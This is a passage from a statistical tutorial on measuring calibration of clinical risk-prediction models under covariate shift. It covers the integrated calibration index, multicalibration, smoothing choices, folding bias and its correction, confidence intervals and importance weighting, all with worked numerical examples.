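This equals the source average if the density ratio and the true risk are uncorrelated among source cases with score s. There are two easy ways for that to happen:

- All inputs with the same score have the same true risk. This is automatic if each score comes from only one input.
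- All inputs with the same score have the same density ratio. If the target had 20% of kind A, 20% of kind B and 60% of kind C, kinds A and B would both be half as common as in the source, and the event rate at 0.4 would still be 0.4.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a single input x that has the two normal distributions described above. For x between −2 and 2, the model predicts 1 − x²/4, while the true risk is 1 − |x|/2. A score of 0.75 can come from x = −1 or x = 1. The shift makes 1 more common and −1 less common, but the true risk is 0.5 at both, so the event rate at this score remains 0.5.

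It also remains wrong, since the prediction is 0.75. The condition preserves the calibration curve, whether or not the curve lies on the diagonal. The ICI can change even when the curve does not, because it also depends on how common each score is. In Dong and colleagues' example, the scores have the same distribution before and after the shift, because the two populations are mirror images and the score ignores the sign of x. In the straight-line example, each score comes from one input, so the curve cannot change, but the ICI rises from 0.04 to 0.072. The new weights make no difference only if the curve starts on the diagonal and the target adds no new scores.

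The condition can fail badly with real data. Dong and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its expected calibration error was then about 1.5% on such pictures and 56% on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### Calibration on many reweighted groups

Developers often don't know where people will use their model, so they cannot check the condition for a particular target. They can instead ask for calibration under many possible changes of mix at once. This is the idea of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to protect subgroups from biased predictions. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, define it by the condition

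E_p[h(X) × (Y − f(X)) | f(X) = s] = 0,

for every score s and every function h in some chosen family. If h is 1 for women and 0 for men, the condition is calibration among women. Other functions give some inputs more weight than others, and the condition then requires calibration in the reweighted population.

The target is the source reweighted by w. If the family contains w, the condition gives

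E_q[Y − f(X) | f(X) = s] = E_p[w(X) × (Y − f(X)) | f(X) = s] / E_p[w(X) | f(X) = s] = 0,

so the model is moderately calibrated in the target. The original model fails this test without anyone having to look at target outcomes. Among source patients who score 0.4, the weighted average of Y − f(X) is ½ × (0.25 × (−0.2) + 1.5 × 0.2) = 0.125 instead of zero.

Another model from the earlier list passes. It predicts 0.2 for kind A and 0.7 for both B and C. Both populations have twice as many patients of kind B as of kind C, so the event rate among patients who score 0.7 is 0.7 in both. The ICI is therefore zero before and after the shift. But the prediction is off by 0.1 for every patient of kind B and by 0.2 for every patient of kind C, and the input-level index rises from 0.08 to 0.12, the maximum under the ratio bound. Multicalibration with a small family can keep the calibration curve on the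 diagonal while errors for individual patients remain and become more common.

A larger family rules out more of these errors. The true risk η satisfies the condition for every function of the inputs, so adding functions never makes the condition impossible to meet. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently rich family, a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every target in a given set. If the family contains every function of the inputs, the condition becomes strong calibration, which is again difficult to check at individual inputs.

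Developers can adjust an existing model to make it multicalibrated using the MCBoost algorithm. At each step, MCBoost finds a weighting under which the current predictions are biased and corrects that bias, repeating until the remaining bias is below a tolerance. Ye and Li prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the algorithm stops after a finite number of steps. In their simulations, using more groups and finer ranges of scores improved calibration but could slightly increase the overall squared error, especially when the data were split into many small cells.

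The tolerance also becomes less strict for unusual targets. If the weighted bias in the source is at most α, Ye and Li's bound for the population reweighted by h is α divided by the average of h. If the target is a group that makes up 5% of the source, the bound is 20α, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a bias of 0.2.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea to estimate the average outcome in populations with no recorded outcomes. The usual method estimates the density ratio for each new target and reweights the source cases. Kim and colleagues instead adjust one model on source data, then average its predictions over the inputs of any target. They prove that this estimate is nearly as accurate as reweighting, with an additional error that depends on the tolerance and on how well the chosen family describes the shift.

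Their theorem needs only a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, which requires the weighted errors to average to zero over all cases rather than at each score. It therefore guarantees approximate mean calibration in the target, but not a small ICI. Ye and Li prove the stronger result that multicalibration itself carries over to the target, provided the family contains the products of the possible density ratios with the functions of interest in the target. If the true ratio is not in the family, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the distance between the true ratio and the nearest ratio in the family.

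Kim and colleagues tested their method, MCBoost, on two American health surveys linked to death records. The surveys sampled some demographic groups at different rates. About 28% of the 20,050 adults in the source survey died within 15 years, compared with about 18% in the target survey. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, overestimated the target's mortality by 1.1 percentage points, and MCBoost reduced the error to 0.5 points. Among people aged 18 to 24, whose mortality was 2.2%, the error fell from 6.0 to 1.8 points. The error fell in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but for people aged 75 or over it rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

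The choice of family mattered in a second experiment, on whether people had voted in the 2014 midterm election. Kim and colleagues artificially exaggerated the difference between an online sample and a set of high-quality surveys. The errors stayed low overall when MCBoost searched for biased weightings with a form of linear regression, but with decision trees they stayed low only if the shift itself followed a decision tree. Developers therefore need a good idea of what kinds of shift to expect, even though they don't need data from the target.

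### Prognosis and diagnosis

Medical researchers might hope to avoid such adjustments by considering the direction of cause and effect. Van Amsterdam treats a change of case mix as covariate shift in prognosis and as label shift in diagnosis. He argues that calibration therefore stays stable for prognosis, while discrimination (how well the model separates people who have the event from those who don't) changes. For diagnosis, he argues that discrimination stays stable and calibration changes.

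Bayes' rule confirms the claim about calibration in diagnosis. In van Amsterdam's simulation, 20% of people have the disease in a screening programme and 50% in a hospital. The distribution of symptoms among the sick is the same in both settings, as is the distribution among the healthy. The odds of disease given any symptoms are therefore four times as high in the hospital. Symptoms that indicate a risk of 0.5 in the screening programme indicate a risk of 0.8 in the hospital, so a model that predicts risk exactly in the screening programme underestimates it in the hospital.

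The claim about prognosis depends on what "calibrated" means. Van Amsterdam formally defines it as moderate calibration, but his theorem assumes strong calibration, meaning that m(x) is zero at every input that occurs in the source. In the theorem, "integrated calibration index" means the input-level index, which is the average of m(x). The conclusion then follows immediately from the ratio bound, since a source index of zero implies a target index of zero.

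A model can meet the definition without meeting the theorem's assumption. The running example could well describe prognosis, yet its ICI rises from 0 to 0.10. Van Amsterdam accepts that average calibration will generally change if the model is imperfect and its error varies with the input. He also notes that changes in variables missing from the model can cause miscalibration. Because strong calibration is so hard to achieve, these exceptions probably cover most real models.

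The two exceptions can describe the same patients. If the hospital records the characteristic that distinguishes kind A from kind B, the example is a covariate shift with an imperfect model. If nobody records it, the two kinds have the same input, and the risk at that input rises from 0.4 to 0.543, which is a change in η.

Van Amsterdam did not test the claim about calibration in imperfect models. His simulated prognosis model has a single feature, and the risk rises steadily with it, so errors at different inputs cannot cancel at the same score. He also reanalysed 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in discrimination was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as he predicted, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. The data included no quantitative measure of calibration.

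He rightly recommends investigating when a prognostic model's calibration changes markedly between settings, though the only cause may be a different mix of patients. Researchers can check this by comparing event rates between the populations within narrow groups of similar patients. If the rates match within every group, as they do for kinds A, B and C, the case mix alone can explain the change.

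### Should a measure of calibration change at all?

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic regard sensitivity to the mix of inputs as a defect. They want to rank models by calibration, and argue that how often a model makes each prediction is irrelevant to whether those predictions are calibrated. They also argue from fairness. If a company uses a model to predict whether applicants will be good hires, and the error differs between men and women, the expected calibration error depends on whom the company chooses to interview.

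An alternative measure, the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), is the squared distance between two conditional mean operators. These operators represent the distribution of outcomes expected at each score. One uses the actual outcomes, and the other uses outcomes that follow the model's own probabilities.

In the simplest version, with a few separate scores, the CKCE is the sum of the squared differences between prediction and event rate at each score, doubled to account for both possible outcomes. It doesn't depend on the number of cases at each score. In Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's example, two inputs each have a true risk of 0.5, and the model predicts 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The CKCE is 2 × (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.10 in any mixture of the two, while the ICI ranges from about 0.1 when almost everyone has the second input to about 0.2 when almost everyone has the first.

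The researchers tested the stability of the CKCE in a simulation with one input between −1 and 1. The true risk was σ(x) and the prediction was σ(5x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This model is far too confident, predicting 0.92 at x = 0.5, where the true risk is 0.62. The inputs followed a truncated normal distribution with a scale of 0.25. The researchers moved its centre from −1 to 1 and drew 1,000 cases at each position. The estimated CKCE stayed roughly constant, apart from random scatter, whereas the expected calibration error and an older kernel measure varied clearly with the centre.

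They also raised or lowered the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 50%. A vision transformer was better calibrated than a ResNet at every brightness according to the CKCE, but according to the older kernel measure, the better calibrated network varied with the brightness. They could not estimate the expected calibration error accurately because there were so many classes.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic expected a constant value because they assumed that covariate shift does not change the event rate at each score. This holds in their simulation because the prediction σ(5x) rises steadily with x, so each score comes from exactly one input and the event rate at that score is the input's true risk. In the running example, the event rate at a score of 0.4 does change, rising to 0.543, and the simple version of the CKCE rises from 0 to 2 × 0.143² = 0.041. This version ignores how common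 each score is, but it still depends on the mix of inputs within each score. For the photographs, nobody verified that images with the same confidence were equally likely to be classified correctly at every brightness.

Even where the premise holds, there is a good case for a measure that changes. People who use a model bear its errors in proportion to the cases they meet. Take the simulated model again and consider six inputs:

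| Input x | True risk σ(x) | Prediction σ(5x) | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.438 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.777 | 0.215 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.924 | 0.302 |
| 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.977 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.262 |

The index is about 0.14 for a hospital whose patients are spread equally over the first three inputs, and about 0.29 for one whose patients are spread equally over the last three. (The input-level and score-level indices are equal here because no two inputs share a score.) The second hospital's predictions are therefore off by about twice as much on average. A measure with the same value for both hospitals would hide this difference from the people deciding whether to use the model.

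An invariant measure can also fail to identify the better model. In the earlier example with risk factors, the line fitted to the source and the line fitted to the target make errors of the same three sizes on different patients, so their simple CKCE values are identical. Each line's index, however, is 0.04 in the population it was fitted to and 0.072 in the other. Each hospital should prefer the line fitted to its own population, and only a measure that depends on the population can show this.

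Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's objection is stronger when researchers compare models tested on different populations, because a lower ICI may then reflect easier patients rather than a better model. Testing both models on the same patients avoids this problem and keeps the weights. In the hiring example, the company could publish separate errors for men and women. These would not depend on how many of each it interviewed, as long as the mix of applicants within each sex stayed the same. They would also show which group has the larger error, which a single CKCE value cannot show.

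## Estimating the index from labelled test data

A hospital that has recorded outcomes for some of its own patients can estimate the score-level index (the published ICI) directly. It doesn't need to know how its patients differ from those in the training data, or whether the difference is a pure covariate shift. If η has changed, the outcomes reflect that too, but the hospital can't tell from the estimate which change caused the error.

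### The procedure

The method of Austin and Steyerberg takes a finished model and proceeds in five steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that nobody adjusts its predictions in the light of the test outcomes.
2. Take a representative sample of n cases from the target population and record each case's score sᵢ and its outcome, 0 or 1.
3. Fit a smooth curve ĉ(s) to the outcomes as a function of the scores.
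4. For each case, calculate the distance between its score and the height of the curve at that score.
5. Average the distances:

estimated ICI = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − ĉ(sᵢ)|.

Common scores occur more often in the sample, so they get more weight in the average without a separate estimate of how common each score is. The median, 90th percentile and maximum of the same distances estimate E50, E90 and Emax.

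The second step matters most under a shift. According to the guide to calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, calibration measures mean little if the test data don't represent the population the model is meant for. A model can look well calibrated overall and still do badly for groups the test data underrepresent.

The procedure doesn't use the inputs after the model has computed the scores, so it estimates only the score-level index. In the target population of the running example, the estimate approaches 0.10 as the sample grows, whereas the input-level index is 0.14. The distance for a single patient doesn't estimate m(x) either. For example, a patient of kind A has a score of 0.4 and a true risk of 0.2, so the model overestimates this patient's risk. But the curve at 0.4 approaches 0.543, which suggests that the model underestimates it.

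### Choosing a smoother

Most scores occur only once or a few times in a sample, so the analyst has to pool cases with similar scores. There are four common ways to do this:

- Loess fits a line or a gentle curve around each score, using only cases with nearby scores and giving the nearest ones the most weight. A setting called the span determines what share of the cases counts as nearby.
- Lowess is an older version of loess with different default settings.
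- Restricted cubic splines are cubic curves that join smoothly at chosen points, called knots, and continue as straight lines beyond the outermost knots. Analysts usually fit them by logistic regression, which keeps the curve between 0 and 1.
- Generalised additive models also use splines, but add a penalty for wiggliness and let the data determine its strength.

Rhodes's *Calibration Curves for Clinical Prediction Models* documents pmcalibration, a package that offers all four. By default, it fits a generalised additive model to the log-odds of the scores. According to the package's description, taking log-odds first appears to improve curves made from splines. Austin and Steyerberg used the scores themselves because one of their models predicted a risk of exactly zero for some patients.

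A curve that is too rigid can miss real errors. In the earlier example, patients score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and every prediction is off by ten percentage points. The true ICI is 0.10, but a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score returns the diagonal, so the estimated ICI would be zero. A curve that is too flexible can overstate the error. If it passed through every outcome, the estimate would be the average distance between predictions and outcomes, which is large even for a perfect model.

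Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, had already tested loess curves in simulations. The curves revealed moderate departures from a straight-line effect and the omission of a moderately strong interaction. They were less effective at revealing a wrong link function, the formula that converts a model's weighted sum into a probability. The patterns were clearer in larger samples and when the outcome was more common.

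### Four models for death after a heart attack

In their 2019 paper, Austin and Steyerberg applied the method to models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of being admitted with a heart attack. They trained the models on 9,298 patients from 1999 to 2001 and tested them on 6,932 patients from 2004 and 2005, using 33 characteristics of each patient. Treatment and the mix of patients may both have changed between the two periods, and the estimates include the effects of any change in either.

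Two of the models were logistic regressions, one with straight-line effects and one with splines for the continuous variables. The others were a random forest and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, straight lines | 0.014 (0.008–0.024) | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 (0.083–0.452) |
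| Logistic, splines | 0.013 (0.008–0.023) | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 (0.076–0.437) |
| Random forest | 0.027 (0.020–0.036) | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 (0.054–0.239) |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 (0.015–0.029) | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 (0.066–0.384) |

The random forest has the worst ICI and by far the best Emax. The straight-line regression predicted risks as high as 0.964, but very few patients scored that high, and its largest error probably occurred among them. Even among patients the regression scored above 0.10, nine in ten were within about 0.060 of the curve. The random forest predicted risks no higher than 0.817, and its errors varied less. Among patients it scored above 0.10, the median distance was 0.056 and the largest was 0.066.

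Emax is also much less certain, because it depends on the part of the curve with the least data. Replacing loess with lowess reduced the Emax of the straight-line regression from 0.238 to 0.158. For every pair of models, the 95% interval for the difference in Emax included zero. The ICI did distinguish some pairs. The random forest's ICI was 0.013 higher than the straight-line regression's, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.019.

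Austin and Steyerberg then calculated the ICI separately for patients with low, medium and high scores.

| Predicted risk | Logistic, straight lines | Logistic, splines | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Above 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

The random forest did as well as the regressions for low-risk patients, and its high overall ICI came from higher-risk patients. The boosted trees did worst for low-risk patients, perhaps because they never predicted a risk below 0.023. An average error of 0.019 is large for patients whose predicted risk is at most 5%.

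Changing the smoother between loess, lowess and restricted cubic splines changed no model's ICI by more than 0.003. That was still enough to reverse which of the two logistic regressions had the lower ICI, so a difference of 0.001 between them is too small to show which is better calibrated.

Austin and Steyerberg also ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older significance test for calibration. It rejected all four models, with p-values below 0.005, but a p-value does not measure the size of the errors.

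### Simulations with a known flaw

The same paper includes two sets of simulations. In the first, each patient has one characteristic x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the log-odds of the event are x + a·x². In the second, each patient has two such characteristics, and the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ + a·x₁x₂. Austin and Steyerberg varied a from 0.1 to 1 and used training and test samples of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 patients each. They repeated every combination 1,000 times. Each time, they fitted one model of the correct form and one that left out the last term.

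For the flawed models, all four measures rose with *a*, as they should. For the correct models, the measures fell towards zero as the samples grew, and Emax fell most. At a given sample size, lowess generally gave the lowest values and restricted cubic splines the highest.

The ICI can detect more of the first flaw than of the second. In the first set, each score comes from a single value of x, so the score-level and input-level indices are equal. In the second set, patients with different risks can get the same score, so their errors can cancel. With a = 1, a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 0 has a risk of 0.50 and one with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 has a risk of 0.27, but a large-sample regression without the product term gives both the same score. Both sets drew the training and test patients from the same population, so neither tested the ICI under a shift.

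The results for the correct models combine two effects. A model fitted to more patients is closer to the truth, and a larger test sample gives a less noisy curve. Because the two samples grew together, the simulations cannot separate these effects. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, adapted the design to separate them. They kept the training sample at 1,000 patients, varied the test sample from 250 to 4,000, and calculated each model's true ICI exactly. They also included predictors that output the true risks.

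### Why the estimate is above zero for a perfect model

The true ICI is zero for these perfect predictors, yet the estimates averaged 0.0245 with loess, 0.0230 with restricted cubic splines and 0.0184 with generalised additive models. Sadatsafavi and colleagues attribute this upward bias to folding. By chance, the estimated curve is sometimes above the diagonal and sometimes below it. These deviations would average out if they kept their signs, but taking the absolute value makes the negative ones positive.

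Suppose the true error at some score is e, and the estimated error follows a normal distribution around e with standard error σ. The average absolute value of the estimate is then

σ × √(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If e is zero, this equals about 0.8σ. If e is several times σ, it is almost exactly |e|, since the estimate then hardly ever has the wrong sign. In an example from the paper, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a true error of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

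The bias is therefore largest for the best-calibrated models, and it can hide the effect of a shift. In the running example, the true ICI is zero in the source and 0.10 in the target. With 100 patients from each population, and the event rate calculated separately at each of the two scores, the estimates average about 0.045 and 0.113, so the estimated rise is typically about 0.07 instead of 0.10. With 10,000 patients from each, the averages are about 0.005 and 0.101.

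Samples of different sizes can instead make it look as if a shift has occurred. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments in which 7% of the 40,830 patients died within 30 days. They fitted one logistic regression to 8,830 patients and another to 500, then tested both on random samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. The "corrected" values use a method described below.

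| Test patients | Trained on 8,830: ICI | Corrected | Trained on 500: ICI | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The estimated ICI of the better model is three times as high with 500 test patients as with 32,000, although the model and population are the same. Developers often have a large source sample, while a new hospital may have only a few hundred patients with known outcomes, so the hospital's estimate will tend to be higher even if nothing has shifted. With 500 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have an estimated ICI of about 0.012, so a result of 0.013 is hardly evidence of miscalibration.

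The same problem affects comparisons between patient groups. If one ethnic group has a tenth as many test patients as another, its curve is roughly three times as noisy. Its ICI can then look much worse even if the model is equally well calibrated for both groups.

### Removing the bias

Squared errors are easy to correct, because the average squared estimate is e² + σ² and one can subtract σ². Absolute errors are harder to correct. A simple approach, the plug-in method, treats the estimated errors as the true ones, calculates the upward bias from taking absolute values, and subtracts it. This usually removes too little where the bias is large, because the estimated errors are already too far from zero.

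Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion, which produced the corrected values in the table. It multiplies every estimated error by the same factor k, between 0 and 1, chosen so that the shrunken errors average to the raw ICI once folding has inflated them again. If the raw ICI is no higher than a perfect model would produce, k and the corrected ICI are both zero. In a worked example with 248 people, the raw ICI was 0.055, and a perfect model would have given about 0.043. Global inversion gave k = 0.68 and a corrected ICI of 0.038.

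With loess, global inversion reduced the average estimate for the perfect predictors from 0.0245 to 0.0083. For the miscalibrated models, it reduced the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical distance between estimate and truth hardly changed, from 0.0127 to 0.0124. When generalised additive models replaced loess, that distance rose from 0.0109 to 0.0120. The correction is most useful when the ICI is low or the sample is small, and has almost no benefit when the curve is clearly away from the diagonal.

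Another solution is to split the data. As the previous section explained, the score-level index is the largest average of h(f(X)) × (f(X) − Y) over all weights h between −1 and 1. An analyst can use one part to decide at which scores the predictions are too high (h = 1) or too low (h = −1), then calculate the average on the other part. Wrong guesses about the direction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true index. For a perfectly calibrated model, the estimate averages zero.

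*V-ECE* (2026) develops this approach with repeated splits and finds it among the most accurate methods for two-class problems on a benchmark built from real classifiers. The approach depends on the direction of the estimated errors but not their size, which may make it less sensitive to a poor smoother. However, it does not provide E50 or E90.

### Confidence intervals

The standard error of the ICI has no simple formula, so analysts use the bootstrap. They draw n cases at random from the test sample, allowing repeats, then fit a new curve and calculate the ICI again. After perhaps 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

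Austin and Steyerberg also resampled the training patients in every round and refitted the model. Their intervals therefore describe how well a method of building models performs, including the variation between training samples. A hospital that is considering one model needs to keep that model fixed and resample only the test patients.

The interval for the ICI can be much wider when it allows for uncertainty in the model's coefficients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, trained a model on 1,231 GUSTO patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another. The estimated ICI was 0.018. Treating the model as fixed gave a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.027. Allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients as well widened it to 0.002 to 0.034, and that uncertainty accounted for about two thirds of the variance.

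They argue for reporting both intervals because developers often update models, and a new version may be calibrated differently. This helps a committee writing national guidelines, but it does not make the current version's error any less certain for the patients who receive its predictions.

Folding affects bootstrap intervals too. Every round produces an ICI above zero, so an interval made from the middle 95% of results can never include zero, which is the true value for a perfectly calibrated model. Resampling also adds noise, which pushes the interval further up. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi suggest applying global inversion within each round. Some corrected values will then be exactly zero, and if at least 2.5% of all corrected values are, the 95% interval includes zero. Nobody has yet tested how often these intervals contain the true ICI.

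### What counts as a good value, and what to report

Austin and Steyerberg reject a universal threshold because the acceptable error depends on the clinical setting and on the consequences of a wrong prediction. An ICI of 0.016 may be harmless when half of all patients have the event, but it is almost a quarter of the average risk in GUSTO. Folding is another reason to reject one, because under a limit of 0.01 on the uncorrected ICI, the better GUSTO model would typically fail in a hospital with 500 test patients and pass in one with 2,000.

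Recent guidance does not treat the ICI as essential. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, assesses 32 measures for medical models that predict a binary outcome. It recommends reporting four things:

- the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures discrimination;
- a calibration plot;
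- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

Putting the plot first makes sense for a single model in a single population, because the plot shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, and at which scores. An ICI of 0.05 could result from either. A number is more useful for comparing several models or hospitals. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi recommend correcting any such number for bias when it accompanies a curve. Readers also need to know the number of test patients, the number of events and which smoother was used, since the estimate depends on all three.

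The GUSTO results give a rough idea of the sample size a study needs. A perfect model's estimated index was about 0.012 with 500 patients, of whom only about 35 would have died. If this noise falls with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 0.003 takes about 8,000 patients. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) treats sample size planning more formally.

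More test patients cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from a small training sample. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley varied the sizes of the training and test samples between 680 and 20,415 patients. For the Brier score, the size of the test sample mattered most, but for the ICI both sizes mattered.

### Adjusting for a different distribution of scores

The "adjusted" ICI that Austin and Steyerberg suggest for comparing studies requires individual patient data from both:

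adjusted ICI = ∫₀¹ |s − c_p(s)| φ_q(s) ds,

where c_p is the calibration curve in the source and φ_q the density of the scores in the target.

The adjustment works if the curve is the same in both populations. This holds for the line fitted to the source in the earlier example with risk factors. With the target's shares as weights, the line's adjusted ICI is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.072, which equals the true ICI in the target.

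In the running example, where the shift moves the calibration curve, the adjusted ICI is zero, although the target's true ICI is 0.10.

Adjusting in the other direction is just as misleading. Combining the target's curve with the source's score distribution gives an index of 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.114, compared with zero in the source. An analyst who believed the adjustment had accounted for the difference in patients might conclude that the risks themselves had changed.

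This is because this method gives all patients with the same score the same weight. A score of 0.4 is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 times as common in the target as in the source, so kinds A and B both get a weight of 0.875. Their actual density ratios are 0.25 and 1.5. Only weights that differ between A and B can move the event rate at this score from 0.40 to 0.543.

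## Estimating the index without outcomes from the target population

A hospital that adopts a calculator for ten-year risk must wait ten years to find out which of its patients had the event. At first it has only their inputs. If it can also obtain source data with recorded outcomes, and the shift is a pure covariate shift, it can estimate the score-level index from the two datasets. The usual method is to reweight the source patients by their inputs.

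### Importance weighting

Let g(x, y) be any number that depends on a patient's input and outcome, such as the squared distance between prediction and outcome. Its average in the target is

E_q[g(X, Y)] = Σ q(x) P(y | x) g(x, y) = Σ w(x) p(x) P(y | x) g(x, y) = E_p[w(X) g(X, Y)],

where the sums run over all inputs and outcomes. The target average thus equals a source average in which each case counts w(x) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The derivation uses the same P(y | x) for both populations, which is the covariate shift assumption. It also replaces q(x) with w(x)p(x), so every input that occurs in the target must be possible in the source.

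For the calibration curve, we add up the weighted outcomes at each score and divide by the total weight there:

c_q(s) = E_p[w(X) Y | f(X) = s] / E_p[w(X) | f(X) = s].

The score-level index in the target is then

ICI = E_p[w(X) × |f(X) − c_q(f(X))|].

Here is the calculation for 1,000 source patients in the running example, using the expected numbers of events:

| Kind | Score | Source patients | Events | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted events |
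|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 400 | 80 | 0.25 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 0.4 | 400 | 240 | 1.5 | 600 | 360 |
| C | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 1.5 | 300 | 270 |

At a score of 0.4, the weighted event rate is 380 / 700 = 0.543. At a score of 0.9, it is 270 / 300 = 0.9. The index is therefore (700 × 0.143 + 300 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.10. This is the correct value for the target population, even though the calculation uses no outcomes from it.

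With real data, the analyst fits the smooth curve to the weighted source cases, then averages the distance between score and curve over the target patients. Machine learning researchers call a version of this estimate the importance-weighted expected calibration error. Moreo describes TransCal, a 2020 recalibration method that adjusts a model's probabilities to minimize this estimated error.

Importance weighting does not make the input-level index easier to estimate, because estimating m(x) from source outcomes still requires repeated inputs or assumptions about η.

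### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Analysts rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it without modelling p and q separately. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use a common method:

1. Combine n_p source inputs and n_q target inputs, and label each with the population it came from.
2. Train a classifier to predict the population from the input. Let h(x) be its estimated probability that a case with input x comes from the target.
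3. Calculate ŵ(x) = (n_p / n_q) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

Suppose there are 1,000 patients from each population. Kind A has 400 source patients and 100 target patients, so h is 0.2 and the estimated ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Kind B has 400 and 600, so h is 0.6 and the estimated ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The factor n_p / n_q, which is 1 here, corrects for samples of different sizes.

Medical statisticians call these inverse-odds weights, because they are proportional to one over the odds that a case comes from the source. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) illustrates them with artificial data in which outcomes are harder to predict at inputs that are more common in the target. The model's mean squared error is 0.47 in the source and 0.74 in the target.

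The classifier's probabilities have to be well calibrated, especially near 1. With samples of equal size, h(x) = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and h(x) = 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double the weight.

The classifier also needs the features that distinguish patients with the same score. If the score is its only input, the result is the adjusted ICI again, which is zero in the running example.

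### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted patients can dominate it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of this cost, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If n_eff is half of n, the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from half as many cases, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves that, in large samples, n_eff / n approaches the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. In the running example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

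0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 1.5² + 0.2 × 1.5² = 1.375.

So 1,000 source patients are worth about 1,000 / 1.375 = 727.

Large weights reduce the effective sample size much more. Suppose a kind of patient makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target. Each such patient has a weight of 50, everyone else has a weight of about 0.5, and 1,000 source patients give an effective sample size of about 40. For the two normal distributions centred on −0.5 and 0.5, 1,000 source cases give about 368. If five independent features each shift by one standard deviation, they give only about 7. Many modest shifts can therefore add up to a severe one, so importance weighting works poorly when the inputs have many features.

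A small effective sample also increases the upward bias from folding. With an effective sample of 40 instead of 1,000, the noise in the curve is about five times as large.

Kish's formula is an approximation, since it ignores which cases get the large weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) measures how much the coverage of weighted prediction sets varies between samples under three shifts, all with an effective sample size 7/16 of the actual one. The variance matched the formula's prediction for one shift, but was 12% above it for another and 27% below it for the third.

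Analysts can limit the noise by clipping, which caps the weights. In the example with a weight of 50, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 287. But the heavily weighted kind then counts for only 17% of the total instead of 50%, so the estimate describes a different population. Flattening, which raises all weights to a power between 0 and 1, involves a similar compromise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) criticises the usual practice of picking a single power, because this leaves out the uncertainty about how strongly to weight.

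### Recalibration methods from 2020

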